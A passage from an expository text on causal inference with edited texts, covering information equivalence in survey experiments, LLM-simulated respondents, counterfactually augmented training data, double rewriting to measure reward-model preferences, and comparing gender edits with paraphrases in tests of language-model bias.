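A model's response to a strange input is a fact about the model. The random forest does respond to the second feature when the two features conflict. Janzing and colleagues are right, about this kind of fact, that only the algorithm matters once an experimenter sets its inputs. The fact is also useful if the model will receive such inputs. A record of a pregnant man may only ever be a typing error, but a classifier will receive favourable horror reviews as soon as a new critic likes horror films.

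Hooker and Mentch's objection applies to the further conclusion that the model uses the same feature on ordinary inputs. The forest's behaviour on conflicting values doesn't show that it uses the second feature on inputs like those in the data. Similarly, a classifier might follow sentiment in ordinary reviews and rely on topic only when a review is unlike those it was trained on.

Even tests that use only natural inputs can fail to show which feature a particular classifier uses. Hooker and Mentch recommend alternatives such as shuffling a feature only among cases with similar values of the others, or removing it and training the model again. If every horror review is negative and every comedy review favourable, shuffling sentiment among reviews of the same genre changes nothing. A model retrained without sentiment could rely on genre, and one retrained without genre could rely on sentiment,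 so neither need lose any accuracy. Both methods would rate both features as unimportant, although the classifier must be using at least one of them, because they measure what a feature adds to the others.

An experimenter who has to use strange inputs can still check how much their strangeness affects the result. If the collection contains even 20 favourable horror reviews, the experimenter can compare the classifier's responses to them with its responses to edited ones. Similar responses would suggest that the result isn't an artefact of the editing. For inputs described by a table of numbers, *Modeling Shipping Emissions* measures how far each case is from the training data and counts the cases whose distance exceeds the 95th percentile of the distances within that data. Images and texts need a numerical representation first, and the distances will depend on the representation the experimenter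 chooses.

Another check is to train several classifiers on the same reviews with different random starting points. If they agree on ordinary reviews but disagree on favourable horror reviews, the training data didn't determine their response to the horror reviews. The result of the edit then shows how one classifier behaves, but not what classifiers generally learn from those reviews. Agreement on the horror reviews would be better evidence of a general tendency, though all the classifiers could still treat unfamiliar reviews differently from ordinary ones.

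## Does validity depend on what the reader or viewer infers?

An edit to a single sentence can leave a text natural and still change what readers believe about things the text never mentions. Political scientists have this problem when they study why democracies rarely fight one another. In a typical experiment, they describe an imaginary country to survey respondents, call it a democracy in half of the copies, and ask whether the United States should attack it. People are less willing to attack the country when it is called a democracy. But the word also makes them more likely to think that the country is in Europe, and they may be reluctant to attack any European country, democratic or not.

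Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, state the condition that such an experiment has to meet. Its two versions are *information equivalent* if

B_i(Z_i = 1) = B_i(Z_i = 0) for every respondent i.

Here Z_i is 1 if respondent i reads that the country is a democracy and 0 if they read that it isn't. B_i is what they believe about background features of the country, such as its location. The researchers want to know how D_i, the belief that the country is a democracy, affects Y_i, support for an attack. They can't set this belief directly, so they change the wording and hope that this changes the belief.

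Statisticians call a variable with this role an *instrument*. The wording is a valid instrument for the belief under four assumptions.

1. The researchers assign the wording at random.
2. No respondent's answer depends on the wording that someone else reads.
3. The word "democracy" makes some people more likely to believe that the country is a democracy, and nobody less likely.
4. The wording affects support for an attack only through this belief.

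The fourth assumption, the *exclusion restriction*, is that the wording affects the answer only through the belief being studied. This is Woodward's requirement that an intervention have no effect by a route that bypasses the feature, with the belief as the feature. The assumption fails if the wording also changes a background belief that affects the answer, so checking for information equivalence is a way to test it.

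Suppose the word "democracy" lowers support for an attack by 12 percentage points and raises the share of respondents who believe the country is a democracy by 60 points. Under the four assumptions, the belief lowers support by 12/0.6 = 20 points among the respondents whose belief the wording changes. But if the word also leads 30% of respondents to conclude the country is in Europe, and this lowers their support by 20 points, then location accounts for 6 of the 12 points, and the belief that the country is a democracy lowers support by only 6/0.6 = 10 points.

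Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because respondents don't know that the wording was chosen at random and take "democracy" as information about the country. Dafoe and colleagues therefore model respondents as *realistic Bayesians*, who know which features go together in the real world and update their beliefs by the laws of probability. If the model is right, the background beliefs that change are about the same variables that confound studies of real countries. Dafoe and colleagues also reviewed survey experiments based on scenarios and found that researchers showed any awareness of the problem in only 14% of them.

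### Three attempts to stop readers from inferring too much

Dafoe and colleagues tested the model on 3,080 Americans in 2015, using a scenario from an earlier study by Tomz and Weeks in which a country is within six months of its first nuclear bomb and has refused all requests to stop. They measured background beliefs with *placebo tests*, which are questions about things that the wording should not affect. They asked about ten features, including region, wealth, religion and alliances. Most of the questions were about the country ten years earlier, so that the answers wouldn't reflect the effects of its present government.

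In the basic version of the scenario, the answers to all ten questions depended on the wording. People who read that the country was a democracy thought it more likely to be rich, mostly white and Christian, and allied with the United States, as real democracies tend to be.

Asking people to think abstractly didn't help. Half of the respondents read that the situation was general and not about a country in the news, but the wording changed their background beliefs about as much as it changed the other half's.

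Another version specified the country's military strength, its trade with the United States, and whether the two were allies. The wording then had less effect on beliefs about these details and closely related ones, such as joint military exercises. It still had large effects on beliefs about region, wealth, religion, race and oil.

The most effective version described a *natural experiment*, an event that decides the outcome more or less by chance. An officer shoots the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president dies and the army takes over, and in the other the bullet hits the president's shoulder and the democracy survives. A difference of a few inches in a bullet's path gives no information about where the country is, so a realistic Bayesian has no reason to change their background beliefs. The reader can, in effect, treat the change in outcome as an outside intervention.

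An earlier draft, *Confounding in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2015), also reports how democratic people thought the country was, on a scale from −10 to 10.

| Version | Background beliefs that depended on the wording | Difference in perceived democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | All ten | 5.5 |
| With background details | The five unspecified ones as much as before, most of the others less | 5.4 |
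| With a natural experiment | Region, religion and race, all less than in the other versions | 4.3 |

Taken literally, the basic text would imply a difference of 8 to 11 points. Respondents who read that the country was a democracy rated it only 3.3 on average, probably because few democracies build nuclear weapons and threaten the United States. When asked for real examples, they often named countries such as Iran and North Korea. Readers' inferences therefore affected even the belief that the wording was supposed to set.

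In this case, the unwanted inferences don't seem to have produced the main result. The word "democracy" reduced support for an attack in every version, and by slightly more in the version with the natural experiment. But that version has its own weaknesses. Readers may sympathise with a president who survives a shooting, although the result was similar when the target was a dictator whose death led to democracy. The story also applies only to fragile governments, because the researchers couldn't think of a plausible accident that would turn a country like Belgium into a dictatorship.

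Adding more details has limits too. No Western European democracy uses Sharia law in criminal trials, so a text that specifies enough features may describe a country that readers find hard to believe. Details can also make the problem worse. The correlation between being a democracy and being a Muslim country is −0.47 worldwide but −0.67 in the Middle East, so the word "democracy" should change readers' beliefs about religion more if the text sets the scene in the Middle East.

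The same problem appeared in three other experiments.

- *A military dispute.* Americans who read that China had shot down an American plane also thought its military had more hostile intentions. This difference disappeared when the planes collided, or nearly collided, by accident.
- *Childcare.* People who read that an employer subsidised childcare also expected it to treat employees better in other ways. When a lottery decided who got a childcare place, the difference shrank but didn't vanish. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that people who won a place may have assumed that the employer offered many of them.
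- *Welfare.* The applicant's name was either typically black or typically white. Stating the applicant's quality as a worker made beliefs about work history and criminal convictions more similar, but the name still affected whether people thought the applicant had grown up poor or would have another child.

The researchers could not find a satisfactory natural experiment for race. They considered twins, one of whom has darker skin because of a rare mutation, but decided that such an odd case would reveal little about discrimination in America.

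### The stated feature and the belief about it

Suppose an editor wants to know how calling a country a democracy in a newspaper affects readers' support for war. If the word makes readers think of Europe, that inference is part of the effect, and a text that prevented it would give the editor the wrong answer. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish this effect of being *described as* a democracy from the effect of *being* one, and say that most survey experiments are about the second kind of effect.

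Whether the edit is valid therefore depends on which variable it is supposed to set. If the variable is the feature stated in the text, the edit can be valid even though it changes readers' belief about Europe, because that belief results from the feature, and Woodward's conditions allow an intervention to affect the outcome through the effects of the variable it sets. If the variable is the belief that the country is a democracy, the edit is not an intervention, because the wording also affects the answer separately, through the belief about Europe.

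A researcher interested in the effect of actually being a democracy has to decide which of the readers' beliefs should be free to change. Readers may conclude that a democracy is less of a threat, and this belief should be free to change because it may be right about a consequence of democracy. If they also infer that the country is in Europe, that belief should have been held fixed, since becoming a democracy doesn't change a country's location. Even then, the experiment shows how people respond to an imaginary country, which may differ from how they would respond to a real one.

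In the conference talk *PolMeth Europe*, Humphreys (2026) argues that specifying more details in a survey text changes the question instead of removing a bias. His example uses abstract variables, but it also works for job applicants. Suppose a good employee must be both skilled and reliable, and a degree makes no difference in itself. Of 16 applicants, four have degrees. All four are skilled, and two are reliable. Of the twelve without degrees, four are skilled, and three of these are reliable. An employer who knows this judges applicants as follows:

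| What the application states | Chance of being good, with a degree | Chance of being good, without a degree | Apparent effect of the degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether the applicant has a degree | 50% | 25% | +25 points |
| Also that the applicant is skilled | 50% | 75% | −25 points |
| Also that the applicant is skilled and reliable | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Each row correctly describes how the employer responds to the degree given the rest of the application. But only the last row gives the effect of the employer's belief about the degree with all other relevant beliefs fixed. Specifying only one of the two details reverses the sign of the effect. An experimenter who doesn't know what employers care about can't tell which row their experiment matches. Humphreys concludes that studies with different sets of details answer different questions, so researchers shouldn't pool their results.

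The distinction also matters for classifiers and language models. Suppose a parent gives a language model a review of a film and asks whether the film would suit a young child. An editor changes "I hated it" to "I loved it", and the model now recommends the film because it infers that the film is less frightening. The edit is a fair test of how the model responds to stated sentiment, but a poor test of how much weight the model gives to a critic's opinion when its estimate of how frightening the film is stays the same.

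### What the writer intends and the reader perceives

Readers may also disagree with the writer about the edited feature itself. Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, consider whether polite complaints get faster replies. They write T for whether the writer intends to be polite and T̃ for whether the reader perceives the complaint as polite, and define two effects on the response Y:

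- the writer's effect, E[Y; do(T = 1)] − E[Y; do(T = 0)]
- the reader's effect, E[Y; do(T̃ = 1)] − E[Y; do(T̃ = 0)].

Pryzant and colleagues distinguish the effect of the writer's intent to be polite from the effect of the reader's perception of politeness. The first is what would happen if someone told writers to be polite, an instruction one could actually give. But the reader decides how fast to reply based on what they perceive. Pryzant and colleagues prove that the two effects are equal, and that researchers can estimate them from existing texts, under much the same assumptions as Gui and Veitch's, including that readers always perceive what the writer intended (T = T̃).

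The effect of intended politeness can easily differ from the effect of perceived politeness if readers misjudge writers' intentions. Suppose clerks see 70% of the complaints meant to be polite as polite, and 10% of the others. If perceived politeness speeds up a reply by five days and the intention has no other effect, telling people to be polite speeds up replies by only (0.7 − 0.1) × 5 = 3 days on average. Someone advising customers needs the three-day estimate, while someone studying how clerks respond to perceived politeness needs the five-day one.

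Researchers usually observe neither T nor T̃, only a label from a word list or a classifier. Pryzant and colleagues show that errors in the label shrink the estimated effect without changing its sign, provided that the label is better than chance, the effect has the same direction in all texts, and the analysis adjusts for the rest of the text. For example, if clerks perceive 90% of the complaints labelled polite as polite, and 20% of the others, a true effect of five days would be estimated as 5 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 3.5 days.

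Imai and Nakamura allow readers to perceive the same feature differently. Readers of a politician's biography, for example, may disagree about what counts as a military background, and their political views may affect both what they perceive and how they rate the politician. Comparing readers who perceive a military background with those who don't would therefore be misleading. Imai and Nakamura instead use the actual feature as an instrument for the perceived one, while holding the other relevant features of the text fixed.

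This also assumes that mentioning military service never makes a reader less likely to perceive a military background, and that it affects the rating only through that perception. The result is an average effect among readers who perceive a military background only when the biography mentions one. If these readers made up 70% of the total, the 4.9 points that Imai and Nakamura estimated for mentioning a military background would correspond to an effect of 4.9/0.7 = 7 points for perceiving one.

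They acknowledge that the second assumption can fail because a mention of military service may influence readers who don't notice it. Dafoe and colleagues' results suggest that it can also fail when readers infer other traits from the mention. A reader who learns that a politician served in the army may infer that the politician is conservative, even if the biography never mentions political views. Keeping the rest of the text the same does not prevent this inference, and the calculation would attribute the inference's effect to the perceived military background. Placebo questions about the politician's views could reveal the problem. Researchers should ask them after the rating, because asking earlier can draw attention to the feature under study.

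### Simulated readers

Many researchers and companies now use language models to simulate survey respondents. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) simulated shoppers with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They varied the price of each of 40 grocery products from zero to twice its regular price and asked the model to fill in other facts about the situation. When the current price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the shopper's last purchase and for a competing product, and a later expiry date.

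Next they asked whether the shopper would buy the product, and compared the answers with those of 991 people. The people's demand fell as the price rose, but the simulated shoppers' demand rose at first and then fell, even excluding the cases where the price was zero. The inferred facts may explain some of this, since a high price is less off-putting if the shopper paid about as much last time and the alternatives are also expensive.

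Gui and Toubia point out that a prompt stating a price of $5 can be read as a question about what a shopper would do if someone *set* the price to $5, or about what a shopper does when the price *happens to be* $5. In Pearl's notation, these are P(purchase | do(price)) and P(purchase | price). The two questions have different answers, so no model, however good, can answer both correctly from the same prompt. A newer model may be better at inferring that a researcher means the first, but the prompt would still be ambiguous.

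They tried the same kinds of remedy as Dafoe and colleagues, with similar results. Specifying the shoppers' age, income and other characteristics improved the answers but didn't solve the problem. When they also fixed the price of the competing product, simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than its competitor, although real shoppers often don't compare prices. In another test, they gradually increased the number of personal characteristics from 14 to 30. The error fell at first and then rose, perhaps because the model gave too much weight to details that real shoppers would ignore.

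Telling the model that the price was random and that the shopper didn't know this worked better. The average difference between the simulated and actual shares of people who would buy a product fell from 0.53 to 0.40 for GPT-4o mini. Error also fell for every other model tested, up to GPT-4.1, by between 1% and more than 60%. This approach is similar to describing a natural experiment, since both make clear that the value carries no information about anything else. However, the new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts customers' behaviour, which may account for some of the improvement.

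A real shopper who reads about a price may draw the wrong conclusions about the shop, but what they paid last time stays the same. Simulated shoppers have a further problem, because the model has to invent their past and can invent a different one for each price. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) calls this *user drift*. In the paper's example, a model plays a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. If the coach uses technical language, the model may make the man a serious athlete, and if the coach speaks in general terms, it may make him less active. If the less active man is more satisfied, his coach may be better, or he may just be easier to please.

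In their notation, A is the coach, L is what the prompt specifies about the user, and X is all of the user's characteristics. In a real randomised experiment, P(X | A = 1, L) = P(X | A = 0, L), because the choice of coach doesn't affect who the user already was. In a simulation, the two can differ. To detect this, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated users about stable traits, such as their race, after the conversation. These questions work like placebo tests. The difference between the two sets of answers is

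½ Σ_z |P(Z = z | A = 1, L) − P(Z = z | A = 0, L)|,

where Z is the trait and the sum covers its possible values. If 60% of the users with one coach say that they played sport at school and 40% of those with the other do, the difference is 0.2. Small samples produce some difference even without drift, and a trait that has little to do with the user's response can make the drift look harmless.

They found evidence of drift in several major families of language models. To reduce it, they asked the simulated users about characteristics that the prompt left open, picked one of the answers at random, and added it to the prompt for both coaches. This helped when the characteristics were relevant to the coaching and the outcome, but less relevant ones had mixed effects and sometimes increased the bias. The method can't guarantee a fair comparison, because stating in a prompt that a man exercises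 twice a week is only roughly equivalent to selecting such men from a population.

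## Do rewritten texts change one feature at a time?

Readers' inferences can spoil an experiment even when the editor changes only the intended words. Editors also change other words by accident. For several years, researchers paid people to rewrite texts. Now they mostly use language models, which have side effects of their own.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had people reverse the sentiment of about 2,500 IMDb film reviews, half of them favourable. Each review went to two online workers, who had to make the opposite label correct, keep the review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. A revision took about five minutes. The researchers read all the revisions, rejected about 2%, and kept one per review.

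Many of the edits were small. One worker changed the description of a world from "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic". Another put sceptical quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic".

Kaushik and colleagues then trained classifiers on the original reviews, the revised reviews or both. The table shows the percentage of new reviews that two of the classifiers labelled correctly. The linear classifier adds up a weight for each word, and BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018.

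| Training reviews | Linear, on originals | Linear, on revisions | BERT, on originals | BERT, on revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 revisions | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both (3,414) | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| About 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The linear classifier trained on originals did no better than guessing on the revisions. It had given large weights to words such as "horror" and "romantic", which the workers left alone when they reversed the sentiment. Training on both versions removes this problem, because each review that contains "horror" is paired with one that also contains it but has the opposite label. Classifiers trained on both versions also did better on other kinds of text, beating classifiers trained on the same number of originals in 14 of 15 comparisons on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews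 and tweets.

The revisions were therefore useful as training data, but there is less evidence that they changed only the sentiment. When two workers revised the same review, the words they changed overlapped by only 26% on average, and by 16% in the longest reviews, so each revision is one of many possible ways to make the edit. BERT also learned to tell revisions from originals with 77% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, so the revisions differed systematically from the originals.

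In the combined training data, half of the revisions are favourable, so a trace that all revisions share doesn't predict sentiment. Only traces that appear in only one direction of revision, such as sceptical quotation marks, can mislead the classifier. In diagnosis, even the shared traces are a problem, because they appear along with the new sentiment.

### When training on revised pairs fails

The process that teaches a classifier to ignore "horror" can also teach it to ignore good evidence. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give an example from natural language inference, the task of classifying whether one sentence follows from another. If a lady is standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza, it follows that "the two children near the lady are eating something". An editor can make the second sentence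 false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If all the editors change the verb, the word "two" occurs equally often with both labels, and the classifier learns to ignore numbers.

Joshi and He prove that adding revised examples makes a simple linear classifier worse if the features the editors change carry too little of the evidence. They also found this problem in data that people had revised. They trained RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, on 1,400 examples in which every edit inserted words. It got 79% right on new examples of this kind, but only 55% when the edit added or removed a negation. When they trained it on ordinary examples instead, it got 69% of the negation cases right.

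More varied edits helped, but more edits of the usual kinds did not. On sentences from a different source, revised pairs were better than ordinary training data only in sets of fewer than about 2,000 examples. They gave BERT a small advantage there but made RoBERTa worse, at 70.0% compared with 73.8%. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) had already reported no benefit on the same task, and sometimes less robust classifiers.

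In ordinary training data for this task, sentences with "no" or "not" are more often contradictions. The editors' revisions strengthened this pattern, and accuracy on test sentences designed to expose reliance on it fell from 57.5% to 49.6%. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, show that training on edited data can also fail to make a classifier ignore a feature if the editor has to guess each input's most likely context.

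Today researchers usually ask a language model to make the edits, mainly because it is cheap. In 2025, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice in succession cost about $60, or roughly a tenth of a cent per rewrite. Some researchers also use a language model to check the results. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) describes using Llama 3 to rewrite the tone of companies' conference calls and a second copy of Llama 3 to judge whether the underlying message is the same. Its author considers it an advantage to use the same kind of model for both jobs, but the judge may then overlook the same side effects as the rewriter.

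### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, accept that the rewrites will have side effects and try to make them cancel out. They study *reward models*, which score a language model's responses to help train it, and want to know how much a feature of a response, such as its length or sentiment, affects the score.

GPT-4o tends to correct typos even when instructed to change only the sentiment. If a reward model penalizes typos, the rewritten response gets a higher score just because they were corrected. Reber and colleagues therefore use a four-step method that never compares a rewrite with an original.

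1. Ask a language model to give the feature the opposite value and change nothing else.
2. Ask it to change the feature back in the rewritten text.
3. Score the two rewrites, and subtract the score of the one without the feature from the score of the one with it.
4. Average the differences over all the texts.

In symbols, let R(y) be the score of text y, and let Re(y, 1) and Re(y, 0) be rewrites of y with and without the feature. The difference for one text is

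R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if the original has the feature, and

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if it doesn't.

Reber and colleagues tested this with a feature that a reward model should ignore, namely whether a film review begins with a vowel. They confounded this feature with typos by misspelling some words in the reviews that began with a vowel. These are the scores of two reviews from the test.

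| Original review | Original | Rewritten | Rewritten back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Begins with a consonant, has no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

Three ways of estimating the effect of an initial vowel give different answers for these two reviews.

- *Comparing the originals* gives −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4.
- *Rewriting once* gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 for the first review and −5.2 − (−5.2) = 0 for the second, an average of −1.0.
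- *Rewriting twice* gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0 for the first review and −5.2 − (−5.1) = −0.1 for the second, an average of −0.05.

Only the last estimate is close to the expected value of zero. The first rewrite corrected the typos and the second left them corrected, so the typos didn't affect the comparison. Another side effect cancelled in the same way. GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" to make the second review begin with a vowel, and it kept the "ex-" when it changed "An" back to "My".

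As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the first two estimates became more negative, while the estimate from rewriting twice stayed near zero. When they applied the method to widely used reward models, they found much smaller effects of length than a comparison of the originals suggested. One of these models had been designed partly to reduce a preference for long answers, and it had reduced that preference less than that comparison implied.

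### Side effects that do not cancel

The cancellation mainly requires that the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. They may vary at random, but the rewriter must be as likely to correct a typo when it adds the feature as when it removes it. Reber and colleagues also assume that the side effects' contribution to the score is added to the contribution of the feature and of everything the rewriter leaves alone. They prove that under these assumptions the estimate is right on average. They present this as proof that the method can work, and don't claim that the assumptions always hold.

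A made-up case shows what happens when a rewrite changes more than one feature. Suppose a reward model gives a review 3 points for being favourable and 2 points for having no typos. The original is unfavourable and full of typos, so it scores 0, and the rewriter always corrects typos. In the second row of the table, the rewriter also calls films "hilarious" whenever it praises them, and removes the word when it makes a review unfavourable. The reward model scores comedies higher, and gives 1 point for the word itself. In the third row, the only other change the rewriter makes is to correct typos, but the reward model gives just 1 point for favourable sentiment if the review has typos.

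| | Original | Made favourable | Changed back | Estimate from one rewrite | Estimate from two | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter corrects typos | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Rewriter also adds "hilarious" to praise | 0 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Sentiment matters less in a review with typos | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The effect of "hilarious" doesn't cancel because the word is present only when the sentiment is favourable. More reviews wouldn't remove the error, since it is the same in each. In the last row, 3 points is the correct effect of sentiment in a tidy review, but the original reviews aren't tidy.

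Comparing the original text with the changed-back version can reveal some side effects. In the table, the difference between 0 and 2 shows that the rewriter did something besides changing the sentiment. But the same difference appears in the second row, because "hilarious" is gone by the time the review is unfavourable again. Tests of whether an image editor can undo its own changes have the same weakness.

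The test with initial vowels was easy in this respect, because a rewriter has no reason to correct more typos when the first letter is a vowel. Reber and colleagues also tested the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, and lengthening a review could well have different side effects from shortening it. Rewriting twice still gave an effect near zero, as they expected, even when they chose the reviews so that the long ones were mostly favourable. Sentiment itself is probably harder to test, because people use different words for praise and criticism.

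### Comparing an edit with a paraphrase

Language models may also change their answers in response to almost any rewording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, gave a model 919 multiple-choice questions about diagnosing patients, leaving out questions where the patient's gender was medically relevant. The model gave a different answer to 14.9% of the questions when they changed the patient's gender, and to 14.1% when they kept the gender and paraphrased one sentence. From the first result alone, people would usually conclude that the model was biased.

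The paraphrases changed about as many words as the gender edits did. The similar size matters because larger paraphrases change more answers. In another test, rewording 5% of the text changed 6% of the answers to one question, and rewording 60% changed 14%. Comparing a three-word edit with a paraphrase that changes thirty words would therefore make the edit look harmless.

The first test used a version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters. A version with 70 billion parameters changed its answers less often, but gave better evidence of an effect of gender. Its answers changed after 7.4% of the gender edits and 6.0% of the paraphrases, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

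Yang and colleagues then repeated part of an earlier study, *MedPerturb*, which had found that models' medical decisions were more sensitive than those of human experts to a patient's gender and style of writing. They asked two models three yes-or-no questions about each of 100 patient descriptions, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. They tested four edits to the descriptions: swapping the patient's gender, removing all signs of it, making the language more uncertain, and making it more colourful. They compared these edits with paraphrases on five measures of change, making 120 comparisons in total.

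Only five of the 120 were significant after correcting for multiple testing. All five came from the colourful language and the smaller model, and none involved gender. Comparing the edits only with the model's randomness, measured by repeating the same text, would have been too weak a check. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit had more effect than this randomness, but in 12 of those 14 its effect was not significantly larger than that of a paraphrase.

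The tests can detect a strong effect. When Yang and colleagues asked the smaller model whether the patient was male, the gender swap changed 87% of its answers. But with only 100 patients, the tests may have missed weaker effects. Yang and colleagues also point out that some paraphrases may have changed the medical meaning, which would make the paraphrases a stricter standard than intended and hide some real effects of the edits.

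### What equal flip rates leave open

The *flip rate* is the share of answers that change after an edit. Two edits can have the same flip rate but different effects. Suppose a model recommends a specialist for 50 of 100 male patients. When an editor makes the patients female, the model withdraws 14 of the recommendations and adds none. When the editor paraphrases the texts instead, the model withdraws seven and adds seven. The flip rate is 14% in both cases, but the gender edit reduces the recommendations from 50 to 36, while the paraphrase leaves them at 50.

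The flip rate also doesn't measure changes in the model's confidence that leave its answer the same, such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%. A small difference between two flip rates may also be real but too small for the sample to detect. For the 919 questions, the reported p-value implies that the flip rate for gender edits could be anywhere from about 2 percentage points lower than the rate for paraphrases to about 3 points higher.

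Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, Alibaba's language model, 4,472 short professional biographies of professors and nurses and asked it which profession each person had. Swapping the person's gender changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing the biography did. But the swap shifted the model's confidence in a clear direction, lowering the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 when the person became female and raising them by about as much when the person became male.

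A fall of 0.5 in the log-odds would have reduced a 50% probability of "professor" to 38%, but the probability was usually far from 50%. The log-odds varied between biographies with a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the answer. The bias was consistent but had little effect on this easy task. It could matter more for biographies that make the profession less obvious.

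The medical results don't rule out a bias of this kind, because a comparison of flip rates isn't designed to find one. Measures based on the model's probabilities are more sensitive, and for the smaller model they also showed no clear difference between gender edits and paraphrases. But they measure only the size of the changes in probability, not their direction, so larger random changes could still hide a small, consistent effect.

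Even a perfect measure of change would not give the effect of gender itself. Yang and colleagues write that their tests measure an average effect over "particular textual versions", not the effect of the underlying variable. An editor can change a patient's gender by replacing the pronouns, replacing the first name, or adding the line "patient gender: female". These versions may have different effects, which would violate the assumption of treatment variation irrelevance.

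The versions can also differ in what else they change. If a description mentions a male patient and "his wife", an editor who makes the patient female has to change either the spouse's gender or the kind of marriage, as in Weinberger's case of the fired employee. A comparison with paraphrases shows how strongly the model responds to rewording in general, but not how much of the remaining effect comes from the patient's gender rather than the patient's marriage.

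### Texts with a known counterfactual

All these methods estimate or limit the damage from imperfect rewrites without knowing what the perfect rewrite would have been. The collections of Toker and colleagues allow a direct comparison with the perfect rewrite, because the researchers wrote the equations that produce the texts. On these collections, rewrites by a language model gave less accurate estimates than looking up similar texts.

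The rewrites were also poor at ranking features. For each text, Toker and colleagues took two changes, such as a different gender and a different education, and checked whether a method correctly predicted which would raise the probability of a given label more. The best look-up method was right 74% of the time, while the rewrites were right 49% of the time, about the same as guessing.

Rewriting had done better on Abraham and colleagues' dataset of restaurant reviews, where people had written the reference edits. Toker and colleagues point out that people and language models both make small changes to the existing text, so the earlier comparison mostly tested how well a language model imitates a human editor. This explanation is plausible, but the restaurant reviews are also much shorter, and their features influence one another less.

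Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model that is now old, rewrote the texts. Newer models are probably more reliable at following instructions to leave other features alone, but even they would have to guess how much a change in one feature should affect the others.

The reference texts have flaws too. Toker and colleagues asked 13 people to check whether the texts expressed the features that the equations had assigned. The checkers found 94% of the assigned values overall, but only 85% in the job applications. Regenerating a text can also change details that no equation mentions. In the example of the nurse called James, the interviewer opens with "Hi James", but when the nurse is a woman, the interviewer doesn't greet her by name. Because GPT-4o is part of the process that generates these texts, this change counts as an effect of gender by definition, though someone who wanted to know how a classifier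 responds to gender alone would call it a side effect.

Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *CasualSynth*, found that language models are especially bad at expressing unusual combinations of features in text. They drew the features of imaginary patients from a known causal model and had a language model turn them into text. A program then read the features back from the text and compared them with the assigned values. On the first attempt, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters expressed the features correctly for 82% of the typical combinations but only 18% of the atypical ones. It often replaced an unusual fact with a more common one.

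Throwing away the failures would therefore remove the cases researchers most need. If such a model were used to write the 480/20/20/480 collection of film reviews, with the same success rates, it would produce about 787 of the 960 ordinary reviews and 7 of the 40 unusual ones. The share of unusual reviews would fall from 4% to 0.9%.

Cheng and colleagues instead tell the model what it got wrong and ask it to try again. After up to ten attempts, it succeeded with 99% of the typical combinations and 88% of the atypical ones. In the film example, this would bring the share of unusual reviews back up to 3.6%.

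However, this check covers only the features on the list. Cheng and colleagues compute counterfactual features as Toker and colleagues do, but use a model that writes the original and counterfactual texts independently. The two texts may therefore differ in anything not on the list, including length, tone and word choice.
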